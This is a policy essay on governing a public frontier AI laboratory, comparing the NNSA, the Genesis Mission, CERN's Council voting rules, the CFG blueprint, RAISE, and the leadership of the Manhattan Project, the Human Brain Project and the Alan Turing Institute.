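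On 18 March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine the threat to the weapons laboratories and the Department of Energy's response. That June, a panel led by former senator Warren Rudman delivered *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). According to the Arms Control Association, the panel blamed "cultural, structural and historical problems" in the department and found that officials were resisting reform even under heavy political pressure. The panel's main proposal was to move all nuclear weapons research and stockpile management into a new, semi-autonomous organisation.

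The rationale for the proposal was that the department had too many other responsibilities. AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999) records that the management of secret weapons work alongside open science came up repeatedly in the panel's report and in Senate hearings. In theory, an agency with a single mission and a clear chain of command would take security more seriously.

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) that October. The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, but its staff answer only to the energy secretary and their own administrator. Clinton disliked this separation and at first told the energy secretary to act as administrator. Congress objected, and the agency got its own administrator in 2000.

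The reform did not solve the security problem. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at an NNSA site in Tennessee and reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. Within months Congress ordered a review of the whole arrangement. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led it.

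At a hearing in 2014 the two men described a culture of mistrust between the NNSA and its laboratories. The people responsible for getting work done often found their decisions "ignored or overturned", according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). Augustine testified that the structure had not produced the effective system Congress intended, the Exchange Monitor reported. In its final report that November, the panel called the governance and many of the practices "inefficient and ineffective", a passage the National Academies later quoted. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015) listed excessive control, risk avoidance and too little attention to results among the panel's concerns.

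Semi-autonomy was a large part of the problem. The energy secretary was still responsible for nuclear weapons but had less control over the people working on them, while the administrator had to work alongside a department that still made many of the rules. Mies (2016) told Congress that trying to set up a separately organised agency inside the department had weakened accountability. The panel wanted to replace the agency with an ordinary office in the department, where the secretary would set policy and a director with undisputed authority would carry it out.

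Besides structure, Augustine blamed complacency and a loss of focus since the end of the Cold War, which would have affected any agency. Some critics thought the panel had misidentified the problem. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Governance Advisory Panel Condones Diminishing Federal Oversight Of Failing Contractors* objected that the proposals would reduce supervision of companies already performing badly. The objection has some force, since Lockheed Martin ran Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, at the time of the review.

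Congress kept the NNSA, which has since taken several steps to improve its management, according to the National Academies. Its history is a reason for caution about creating a separate security agency to protect an AI laboratory. Such an agency can make rules and order inspections, but it cannot easily make researchers care about security. If one person runs the research and another controls the security budget, each can blame the other for a leak. A director who is responsible for both, and can be dismissed for failing at either, has more reason to do both well.

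### The Genesis Mission

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to build a computing platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models. Researchers are to use it to train models for particular sciences and to automate experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership", while Darío Gil, the energy department's under secretary for science, runs the programme day to day.

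The order also requires the secretary to vet everyone who uses the platform, impose cybersecurity rules on outside partners and settle who owns inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI. It leaves almost all of the details to the department. It also provides no money, so the programme depends on what Congress approves.

The Department of Energy announced its first investments, worth more than $320 million, two weeks later (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Congress had already set aside $150 million for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS considers the laboratories' decades of archived scientific data one of their main attractions for this work, although much of it still needs cleaning before anyone can train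 a model on it.

The Department of Energy announced the agreements with companies on 18 December 2025 in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with chipmakers and cloud providers. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which commit the parties to very little. OpenAI's, for example, covers sharing information and leaves projects to later agreements, according to the company's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

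OpenAI had already agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network in 2025 and by August was running OpenAI's o3 on it for scientists at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The weapons scientists can therefore use a company's model without sending the company secret data, and a government laboratory is guarding a copy of a private developer's weights.

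Using company models leaves the laboratories dependent on their suppliers. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A copy on a laboratory's own machines is harder to switch off from outside. But models become outdated quickly, and a laboratory in a dispute with a developer may be left with an old one.

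In July 2026 the department chose the first 278 Genesis projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 projects, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). In October the department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The larger awards include funding for a digital model of a fusion machine and a system for running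 particle accelerators.

It is too early to judge the Genesis Mission's scientific results. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), but there is no agreed way to measure that. So far, the Department of Energy has mainly succeeded in recruiting partners. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

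The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft would instead provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In early December 2026 the laboratories were still operating at the previous year's funding levels, under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale without Congress. Zhang notes that Gil has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for Genesis.

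Even the full $1.2 billion would have been far less than the €35 billion over three years that the Centre for Future Generations estimated a European laboratory would cost. Genesis can spend much less because it gets general-purpose models from companies and concentrates on applying them to science.

### Which features suit frontier AI

The American system is best suited to hosting and testing other people's models. The weapons laboratories already have classified networks, cleared staff and experts who can recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear physics. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on ways to measure how scientists can safely use AI in a biology laboratory. A new testing institute would need years to build the same facilities and expertise, so it could save time by renting space at a national laboratory.

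Building frontier models is harder to fit into a national laboratory, partly because the equipment ages so quickly. An X-ray source can be useful for 30 years with upgrades, while a set of AI chips may be well behind the best after three or four. Venado was the 11th fastest supercomputer in the world in June 2024 and the 19th by August 2025. In July 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, with a newer generation of Nvidia chips. If a laboratory buys $1 billion of chips and replaces them every four years, it needs $250 million a year just to stay the same size.

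The US budget system is poorly suited to replacing equipment regularly. The federal government has no separate budget for long-term investments, so new equipment competes with salaries and everything else in the annual budget. When money was short, the laboratories often put off repairs, and by 2014 they had a maintenance backlog of $2.2 billion. Although a laboratory can work in a shabby building for years, it cannot train a competitive model on chips from two generations ago. Renting computing power would avoid some of the replacement cost, but it means trusting somebody else's data centre. The NNSA is trying a compromise for its own secret work, a classified cloud that it opened with Amazon Web Services in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026).

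The contractor's freedom to set pay also helps less in AI. A laboratory can pay far more than a ministry can, but leading AI companies have offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars. The national laboratories have traditionally made up for lower pay by offering physicists equipment they could not find elsewhere, but in AI the companies have better equipment too.

An operator could use its fee to narrow the pay gap with companies for a few people. Los Alamos had about 9,500 staff in 2014, so its operator's whole fee would have added less than $7,000 to each salary. Divided among 100 AI researchers, the same sum would be over $600,000 each. A public AI laboratory is therefore more likely to compete on pay if it is small, or if it reserves high salaries for the few jobs that companies also want to fill.

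Finding an operator would also be difficult. The organisations that know most about training frontier models are the companies that sell them, and a company that ran the public laboratory would learn what its competitor was doing. The US government has partly solved this problem before. From 1949 to 1993, the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia without making a profit, although it also built missile systems for the army. A university or non-profit would have no commercial models to favour, but few have managed a training run on thousands of chips.

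The contract is the part of the system that a new AI body could most easily copy. If EFAI's founders put the research in a separate non-profit company funded by the EDIC, they would be close to the American arrangement. The member states could then give the company a fixed term, publish an annual grade and keep the right to replace it. The threat of replacement would be credible only if the EDIC owned the weights and research records from the beginning, because otherwise the company could keep the laboratory's most valuable work when it lost the contract.

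## Governing boards and voting rules

An American national laboratory answers to one department with one head. When several governments share a laboratory, they need a governing board, and its voting rules determine how many of them must agree to approve a decision.

### What a board should decide

The board should decide what the laboratory is for, how much it may spend, who runs it and which countries are members. These decisions commit the member countries' money or change the terms on which those countries joined. Managers should not make them, because they would be setting their own budget and choosing their own director.

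Management should make most other decisions. If a training run fails at night, somebody has to decide within hours whether to restart it, and delegates in seven capitals cannot do that. Delegates may also have the wrong incentives. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) warn in *Building CERN for AI*, CFG's blueprint, that governments with influence over individual programmes might favour the ones that help their own industries. They prefer the European Space Agency's arrangement, in which the member states' council oversees strategy and the director general runs operations.

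They also think that many public institutions supervise the wrong things. Auditors can trace the spending in a small sub-project, but nobody can explain why the larger programme started. One example is the American nuclear weapons budget, which is divided into 1,278 pots of money.

It is not always clear whether the board or the director should make a decision. A chip order, for example, might be a routine purchase or the laboratory's largest commitment in years. The founders can set a spending limit above which the director needs the board's approval, and list a few decisions, such as releasing a powerful model, that always need it. The limit should be a share of the budget, because a fixed sum would send more and more routine purchases to the board as the laboratory grew.

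### The CERN Council

CERN's founders had to get twelve governments to share one laboratory. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed the idea at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, supporting regional laboratories. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of science, and Edoardo Amaldi then toured Europe to persuade governments, according to Seifert. In February 1952 the states agreed to set up a provisional council, which drafted CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953).

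Nine countries signed the CERN Convention on 1 July 1953 and the other three promised to follow, according to CERN's archives. It came into force on 29 September 1954. Only seven states had to ratify it, as long as they included Switzerland, the host, and would together pay at least 75 per cent of the contributions. No other small country could therefore delay the start by ratifying late.

Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote. By custom one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientists, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The majority required depends on the decision. CERN now has 25 members, so the rules work out as follows:

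| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member state; amend the Convention | All member states | 25 |
| Start a new programme; appoint or dismiss the director-general; set the scale of contributions; expel a state that breaks its obligations | Two thirds of all member states | 17 |
| Adopt the budget | Two thirds of the states voting | 17 if all vote; 9 if only the quorum of 13 votes |
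| Most other matters | Simple majority of the states voting | 13 if all vote; 7 if only the quorum votes |

An absence or abstention makes it harder to start a new programme but does not count as a vote against the budget. This seems sensible, because a laboratory can go without a new project for a while but has to pay its staff every month.

The Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, whatever majority the rules require. Its rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) define consensus as general support, with no vote and no state objecting. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent. The Council formally requires consensus for only a few decisions, such as admitting an associate member.

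States can also avoid a dispute by staying out of a programme. At CERN, every member must take part in at least one basic programme, but other programmes are optional. A state pays only for the programmes it joins, and on most questions within a programme only the participants vote. A state that joins late also helps pay for equipment the others have already bought. An AI laboratory could copy this arrangement for work that some members find too risky or too military. It would then have to decide whether a state that stayed out could use the resulting model, a problem CERN avoids by publishing its results.

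Member states contribute according to national income but have equal votes. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined. The other members can restore it by a two-thirds vote if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

Two committees prepare the Council's decisions. The Scientific Policy Committee judges the scientific merit of proposed work and advises on the research programme. Its members are scientists elected by the committee and appointed by the Council for their eminence, regardless of nationality, and some come from countries outside CERN. The Finance Committee has a representative from every member state and examines the budget. If it withholds its support from a proposal that needs it, the Council sends the proposal back for another attempt. If the committee refuses again, the Council may vote anyway.

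CERN's Scientific Policy Committee would be harder to reproduce in AI, because many of the people best able to judge a frontier training plan work for competing companies that would like to see it. Particle physicists outside CERN rarely work for a commercial competitor. An AI body could appoint academics and former company employees, but it would need to keep replacing them because their knowledge would quickly go out of date.

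### The Member Representative Board

Petropoulos and colleagues took several ideas from CERN but changed the board itself. Each country would nominate one political representative to a Member Representative Board, and the other members would have to approve the choice by a large majority. The board would:

- appoint the executive director and, if necessary, replace them;
- choose the first members of two expert advisory boards;
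- set the terms of membership and decide on expansion;
- approve major decisions to scale up or distribute a model.

Management would run everything else and report every quarter, but it would need the board's permission to add layers of hierarchy. Companies could advise but not vote.

The blueprint has no equivalent of CERN's scientific delegates. It argues that AI has become a geopolitical matter, and that a board that looked politically neutral would encourage governments to exert influence out of sight. But a scientist with a vote can challenge the director in front of the people who control the budget, and an adviser may never get that chance. CFG itself later recommended that EFAI mix technical and political people in its governance, which CERN does with little downside by pairing scientific and political delegates.

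The blueprint also replaces one vote per state with votes that depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Suppose that seven members contribute 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the money and have votes in the same proportions. Under a two-thirds rule, the largest member and any one other could block a proposal, while the four smallest together could not. If each member had one vote and a proposal needed five, any three could block it, including three that together contributed only 20 per cent. Weighting would therefore reassure the main funders, who might otherwise refuse to pay €35 billion into a project that small contributors could stop, but it would also give the smallest members little reason to attend board meetings.

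The European Commission might have a seat on the board to break ties. This vote would matter only for minor decisions, because major ones need two thirds and would fail on a tie anyway.

Membership would have two tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and could use cloud-based products and take part in non-sensitive basic research. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be full members from the start. Admitting later members could require a supermajority of full members and a separate supermajority of founders, so that newcomers could not outvote the founders on whom to admit next. For serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission, the board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access or expel it.

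CERN has had separate tiers for associate members and observers for years. Tiers matter more in a laboratory with secrets, because they determine who can see the model weights. At CERN a single state can keep an applicant out, whereas under the blueprint a large enough majority could admit a country that one founder did not trust. That founder would probably respond by withholding its own data and experts. Unanimity is a sensible rule for admission to the top tier, even in a body that decides nearly everything else by majority, because delaying a new member's entry usually does a laboratory little harm.

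### The arithmetic of a vote

The voting threshold can greatly affect whether a proposal passes. In a simple model where each of *n* members independently backs a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that all of them back it is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.9 and there are seven members, as in EFAI's future assembly, the chance of unanimity is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

A lower threshold also lets a proposal through when some members object. The chance of exactly six votes in favour is 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or 37.2 per cent, because any one of the seven could be the objector. The chance of exactly five is 21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1², or 12.4 per cent, because there are 21 possible pairs of objectors. Adding these to the 47.8 per cent chance of unanimity gives a 97.4 per cent chance that a proposal passes under a five-vote rule.

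| Members and rule | Each member 90% likely to agree | 70% likely | 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 members, all must agree | 48% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 7 members, five votes | 97% | 65% | 3% |
| 7 members, four votes | 99.7% | 87% | 13% |
| 27 members, all must agree | 6% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

Lowering a seven-member board's threshold from unanimity to five votes provides almost all the gain in popular proposals' chance of passing. Lowering it further to four adds less than three percentage points. It also makes the board over four times as likely to approve something most members are inclined to reject, as the last column shows. Five out of seven therefore looks like a good general rule for large commitments, though contested proposals would pass noticeably more often with four.

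The effect grows when a project needs several approvals. If a laboratory needs its seven-member board to approve a budget, a chip purchase and a training run, and each member is 90 per cent likely to agree each time, all three pass only 11 per cent of the time under unanimity but 92 per cent of the time if five votes are enough. Rejected proposals can come back. If the board met every quarter and its members voted afresh each time, a proposal would need about two meetings on average to win unanimous approval. With 27 members, it would need 17 meetings, or about four years.

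Governments' interests overlap, which makes unanimity easier to reach than if they voted independently. If all seven members always took the same view, a proposal with a 90 per cent chance of winning over one of them would have the same chance of winning over all. Governments also bargain, so a director who expects an objection can change the proposal before the meeting or offer the reluctant state something else it wants.

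The model also represents a veto only as an obstacle. A small state may refuse to join without one because it fears that the large members will take the contracts and jobs. A main funder may want one for the opposite reason, and can stop paying if it doesn't get one. Majority voting does little good if it drives away members whose money or computers the laboratory needs.

The CERN Council gets close to unanimity because delegates settle most objections before a vote. The model leaves this out by treating states as voting independently. Under that assumption, 25 states would agree unanimously on nine proposals out of ten only if each were 99.6 per cent likely to back any given proposal.

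### RAISE and the case for a network

The European Commission chose a much looser structure for RAISE, its scheme for AI in science. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that connects existing research groups, supercomputers and funding programmes. It began in November 2025 as a €107 million pilot. In *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the Commission promised member states, companies and scientists a say in governing RAISE, but planned to develop the long-term arrangements under the EU budget that starts in 2028.

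For now, the Commission's research department handles the use of AI in science and its digital department handles research on AI itself, according to notes from a Brussels meeting (Čechmanová, 2026, *IGLO Digital Working Group*). The European Science Foundation leads SCIANCE, a three-year, €3 million project that is testing a secretariat for RAISE. The Commission wants 15 academics on an advisory board.

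The Commission's main argument for a network is that Europe already has good researchers and computers but scatters its efforts. It hopes that connecting them will create a critical mass without waiting for a new site, and let RAISE grow as researchers' needs change. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in its research department, said that scientists had favoured linking and strengthening what exists over building new infrastructure in discussions, as Science|Business' *Commission to adopt AI in science strategy on October 7* reported. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the Commission's scientific advisers, argued that a distributed institute would include every part of Europe and give everyone easy access. She also thought a single physical site was outdated now that people work from home, according to Science|Business.

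There is also a political argument for a network, which avoids choosing one member state as host over the other 26. In an earlier debate between supporters of a hub and of a network, Times Higher Education noted that member states might fear a central site would undercut their national AI strategies.

These are good arguments for a scheme that helps scientists use AI. A chemist in Lisbon can get data, computing time and help without moving to another country. By October 2026 RAISE had a website with a registry of good practices. *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* (Chiang Jurado, 2026) describes one of them, a service that lets researchers run image-analysis models without computers of their own. The arguments are much weaker for building frontier models, because people cannot work remotely on weights that must stay inside a sealed building, and a network cannot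 easily move all its chips to whichever project is going best.

In *The RAISE trilemma*, a press release of October 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) said that the European Commission had to choose between giving academics more computing power, running an agency that turns research into products, and building a frontier laboratory with its own staff, because trying to do all three risked undercutting each of them. For the agency, CFG thought the planned structure involved too many parties and was "slow-moving, and likely consensus-based".

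The part about consensus was a prediction, since the Commission had not finished designing the governance. CFG expected key decisions to need the support of at least 14 of the 27 member states, which is only a bare majority. In the voting model, a proposal would pass about 86 per cent of the time even if each state were only 60 per cent likely to support it. A formal threshold that low would not make RAISE slow, although the officials running it might still wait for everyone to agree.

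CFG's argument about speed was stronger. The Commission announced the academic advisory board in October 2025 but did not invite applications until June 2026, with a deadline of 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Recruiting 15 unpaid or lightly paid advisers should not take most of a year. This looks like ordinary administrative delay, and a different voting rule would not have prevented it.

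Other critics want the Commission to follow CERN more closely. Hoos and Irgens lead CAIRNE, the confederation of AI laboratories formerly known as CLAIRE. In February 2026 they published its list of the six attributes behind CERN's success:

- a treaty between governments, which gives it legitimacy and financial stability;
- independence from industry, from any single state and from bodies such as the Commission, with public money only;
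- a scientific and a political delegate from each member;
- large, stable, long-term funding;
- one physical location for talent and equipment;
- scientists who come from all over Europe and later take their knowledge home.

RAISE has little of this beyond plans for researchers to move between institutions. But the list comes from one successful organisation, so it cannot show which attributes caused the success. The treaty, for example, does less to guarantee funding than Hoos and Irgens suggest. A CERN member can normally leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so governments have kept paying for decades mainly because they wanted to stay.

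### Does consensus make a body slow?

CERN is a counterexample to CFG's claim that consensus makes a body slow. Its first large accelerator, the proton synchrotron, started up in 1959, five years after the Convention came into force, and was then the most powerful in the world. The Council later backed the Large Hadron Collider, a far bigger project, until it was finished. The United States needed no other government's approval to build a giant collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent. Consensus takes time to reach, but once every member has accepted a project, fewer are likely to reopen the decision when costs rise.

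The history in *High Modernity in Geneva*, a scholarly chapter on CERN, suggests why its member states could agree. By the early 1960s Europe's physicists had accepted that they needed a shared machine for their research, so they stopped giving their governments conflicting advice. As comparable accelerators elsewhere closed or were never built, leaving CERN became even less attractive. The members also made allowances for one another, as when Britain and then Germany had budget troubles in the 1980s and 1990s.

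CERN's early decisions were fast partly because its scientists pressured the Council. They regularly told the delegates that a decision was urgent, warned that the Americans would get there first and presented plans that were hard to reverse. The civil servants on the Council found it difficult to argue. A director of a public AI laboratory could make the same claims about American and Chinese companies, with more justification, and a board without technical members would find them just as hard to check.

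AI researchers are also much less united than CERN's physicists were. They disagree about whether to build larger language models or look for another method, and those who dislike the public laboratory's choice can join a company. Their governments will therefore hear conflicting advice, which makes a habit of deciding by consensus riskier than it is at CERN.

Whether somebody can call a vote when talks stall seems to matter most. The EU's Council of ministers also usually looks for consensus, but any member state can ask for a vote, according to EU Monitor's *Council voting methods*. It still adopted the EuroHPC regulation within eight months. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to accept a reasonable compromise, whereas a government with a veto can hold out for more.

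Even so, CERN plans slowly. Its 2020 strategy made a new electron–positron collider the highest priority after the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN published a feasibility study for one in 2025. Meanwhile, the physicists had started another strategy update in March 2024 and collected 263 written submissions, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*. On 22 May 2026 the Council adopted the result, which names the Future Circular Collider as the preferred next machine. All the national delegations supported it, according to CERN. The Council still has to find the money, and CERN's *Council Resolution on the 2026 update of the European Strategy* (2026) gives 2028 as the possible date for a final decision.

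Eight years from priority to decision is tolerable for a collider, because the laws of physics will not change by 2028 and a machine that will run for decades deserves a careful study. The cost of developing a frontier AI model, by contrast, would rise about twelvefold in the two years between the Council's resolution and its decision, at the 3.5-fold annual growth that CFG cites. A laboratory that planned its models this way would be seeking funds for models that were already obsolete.

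An AI body can plan some things a decade ahead, including its site, its electricity supply and its members' basic contributions. For everything that changes faster, the board could set limits and let the researchers work within them. CERN's management, for example, capped investment in the Large Hadron Collider's two largest experiments at 475 million Swiss francs each, and the physicists gave up some features to stay below the limit. An AI board could approve a total for compute over several years and let the director move it between projects without another vote.

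The board would also need to meet quickly when something unexpected happened, such as a rival's breakthrough or the theft of a model. Under CERN's rules, five member states or the Council's president can call an extraordinary session at ten days' notice, and the president can waive the notice period in an extreme emergency.

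## Directors and the balance of technical and political leadership

A board that meets a few times a year has to leave most decisions to a director. In a frontier AI laboratory, many of these decisions need technical and political judgment at once, and few people are good at both. If engineers find a security flaw a week before a large training run, the director has to know how serious the flaw is and how several governments will react to a missed deadline.

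### Who leads, and who can remove them

The usual candidates for director are scientists, company founders and officials. A well-known scientist attracts other scientists and can recognise a bad research plan, but may never have managed more than a few dozen people and may be biased towards a favourite theory. A founder has experience of hiring quickly and spending investors' money under pressure. However, a start-up's investors mostly share the same goal, while the governments behind a public laboratory often have different ones. An official can get a budget approved by a finance ministry and knows how to handle secret information, but has to take much of the technical advice on trust.

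Some bodies appoint two heads, one responsible for the science and the other for money, security and dealings with government. This works until a decision falls within both roles, as a large chip purchase would. Then the two have to negotiate, or someone above them has to decide. In a milder version, a part-time chair deals with politicians and a full-time director runs the laboratory.

The power to appoint a director usually comes with the power to dismiss one. CERN's Council has both, and it normally appoints a director-general for five years. In a ministry unit, both powers belong to ministers or senior officials. But the two decisions can require different majorities. If a seven-member assembly like EFAI's needed five votes for either, any three states could protect a director whom the other four wanted to remove. If four votes were enough for dismissal, the director would always need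 the support of a majority. That is reasonable for a manager but risky for someone who may have to block a model release that most members want. The founders could allow four votes to dismiss a director for listed reasons, such as misconduct, and require five in all other cases.

The right term length is also different in AI. Five years is a small part of a particle collider's life, but a director chosen for expertise in one AI method may be out of date before a five-year term ends. Shorter terms solve that problem, but a director who needs reappointment in two years has a reason to avoid upsetting anyone.

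### Groves and Oppenheimer

Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took charge of the American atomic bomb project in September 1942. The next month he chose Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to direct the laboratory that would design the bomb. Many physicists found the choice odd, because Oppenheimer had never run a large organisation and, unlike some of the people he would direct, had no Nobel Prize. Army security officers distrusted him because he had communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 Groves overruled them and ordered his clearance, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

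Groves and James Conant, who was president of Harvard and a senior government science adviser, had described the division of authority in a letter to Oppenheimer that February. Oppenheimer was responsible for the scientific work and for making sure the civilian staff kept it secret. An army officer commanded the post, guarded the site and looked after the housing. Both men answered to Groves, who controlled the money, the supply of scarce materials and the security rules, including his policy of telling people only what they needed to know. Groves answered to a small military committee and the secretary of war.

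The scientists had helped to shape this arrangement. Groves at first wanted to put them in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists from the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, objected that a military chain of command would ruin the research. Bacher took a post on the condition that his acceptance letter would count as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. Groves and Conant postponed the change to a later stage of the work, and it never took place.

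The arrangement had its hardest test in the summer of 1944. Measurements showed that plutonium from the new reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-type weapon the laboratory had been designing for it. Oppenheimer abandoned the design in July, and in August he reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a much harder method that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. He put Bacher and the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of two new divisions. The laboratory tested the implosion weapon on 16 July 1945.

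A general could have ordered the change of plan, but the scientists were more likely to give up over a year's work for Oppenheimer, a physicist they respected. Oppenheimer relied on Groves for materials and people, including hundreds of soldiers with technical training. This is good evidence that a technical director and a powerful official can quickly change a project's direction by working together.

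The case is hard to copy, however. The country was at war, the money was almost unlimited, and very few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The two men were not equals either, since Groves could settle any dispute between them. He was also too busy to interfere much in the physics. Los Alamos cost about $74 million of the nearly $1.9 billion the project had spent by the end of 1945, and most of the rest went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium. An official whose only responsibility was one AI laboratory would have far more time to second-guess its director.

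### The Human Brain Project

The European Union gave scientists much more control over the Human Brain Project, which it chose in January 2013 as one of two research "flagships". Each was supposed to cost about €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss technical university EPFL, had conceived the project and wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. He and two other scientists formed the executive committee that ran it.

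In spring 2014 the project's leaders left a group of cognitive neuroscientists out of the core plan for the next phase. That July, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They argued that the project was too narrow and its management opaque, and they called for an independent review. They also threatened to boycott the partner projects that national funders were supposed to pay for, a serious threat because the plan relied on those funders for about half of the money.

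A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, published a report in March 2015 that supported the critics on most points. The committee found that the project's coordinator chaired the decision-making bodies, sat on the advisory boards and also reported to them. The project's directors had already voted in February to dissolve its committee of three. The new structure separated the board that set the scientific programme from the one that represented the partner institutions. In 2016 Katrin Amunts, a neuroanatomist, became the project's scientific leader.

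The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Its later work focused on brain atlases, data and software that other neuroscientists could use. The dispute and the reorganisation took up about two of its ten years.

A scientist can still be the right person to run such a project. Markram's ambition won the funding, and the leader who took over the science after the reform was also a scientist. The problem was that nobody inside the project had both the independence and the authority to reject Markram's plans. Some of the people who divided the money also received it, and scientists who disagreed had little choice but to complain in public.

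A public AI laboratory could easily have the same dispute, because a director who has spent a career on one method will tend to protect it when money is short. EFAI's director will need advisers who do not depend on the laboratory for funding and can tell the assembly directly when EFAI's bet on work beyond large language models seems to be failing.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute had the opposite problem, because scientists felt they had too little influence over its managers. Five British universities and a public research council founded the charity in 2015. *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* (Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni, 2024) reported that a review panel later found the institute's centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community. The paper used this finding to argue against a single European institute.

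Jean Innes became chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute in July 2023 after working at the Treasury, Amazon and Faculty, a British AI company. The institute also had a chief scientist, so it already combined managerial and scientific leaders. Carter reports in *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues* that under Innes it reorganised its work around sustainability, health and national security, and appointed four new directors to lead the effort. All four were men, and in early 2024 more than 180 staff signed a letter objecting to the appointments and asking what the institute was doing about diversity.

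The institute then began closing projects and cutting jobs. In December 2024, 93 employees told the board they had no confidence in the executive team. The following summer, while the technology secretary was pressing the institute to focus on defence, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its funding. Innes announced in September 2025 that she would leave.

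The Turing's role had also become less clear since the government set up its own AI institute. In July 2025 a member of parliament formally asked how the two differed. The minister replied that the AI Security Institute researched the risks of advanced AI, while the Turing was the national institute for data science and AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A year later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had broken up the science ministry, as The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* reported. The ministry had put pressure on the Turing, and the institute had lost its chief executive in the dispute less than a year before the break-up.

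A chief executive with a scientific reputation might have had more authority with the staff, but this may well not have helped, because any director who closed projects would have upset the people working on them. It would have helped even less with the minister. The Turing case is better evidence about the effect of an institute's mandate than about the effect of its director's background. Innes had to satisfy founding universities that wanted breadth, staff who wanted a say and a minister who wanted defence research, and nobody had settled whose demands took priority.

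### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

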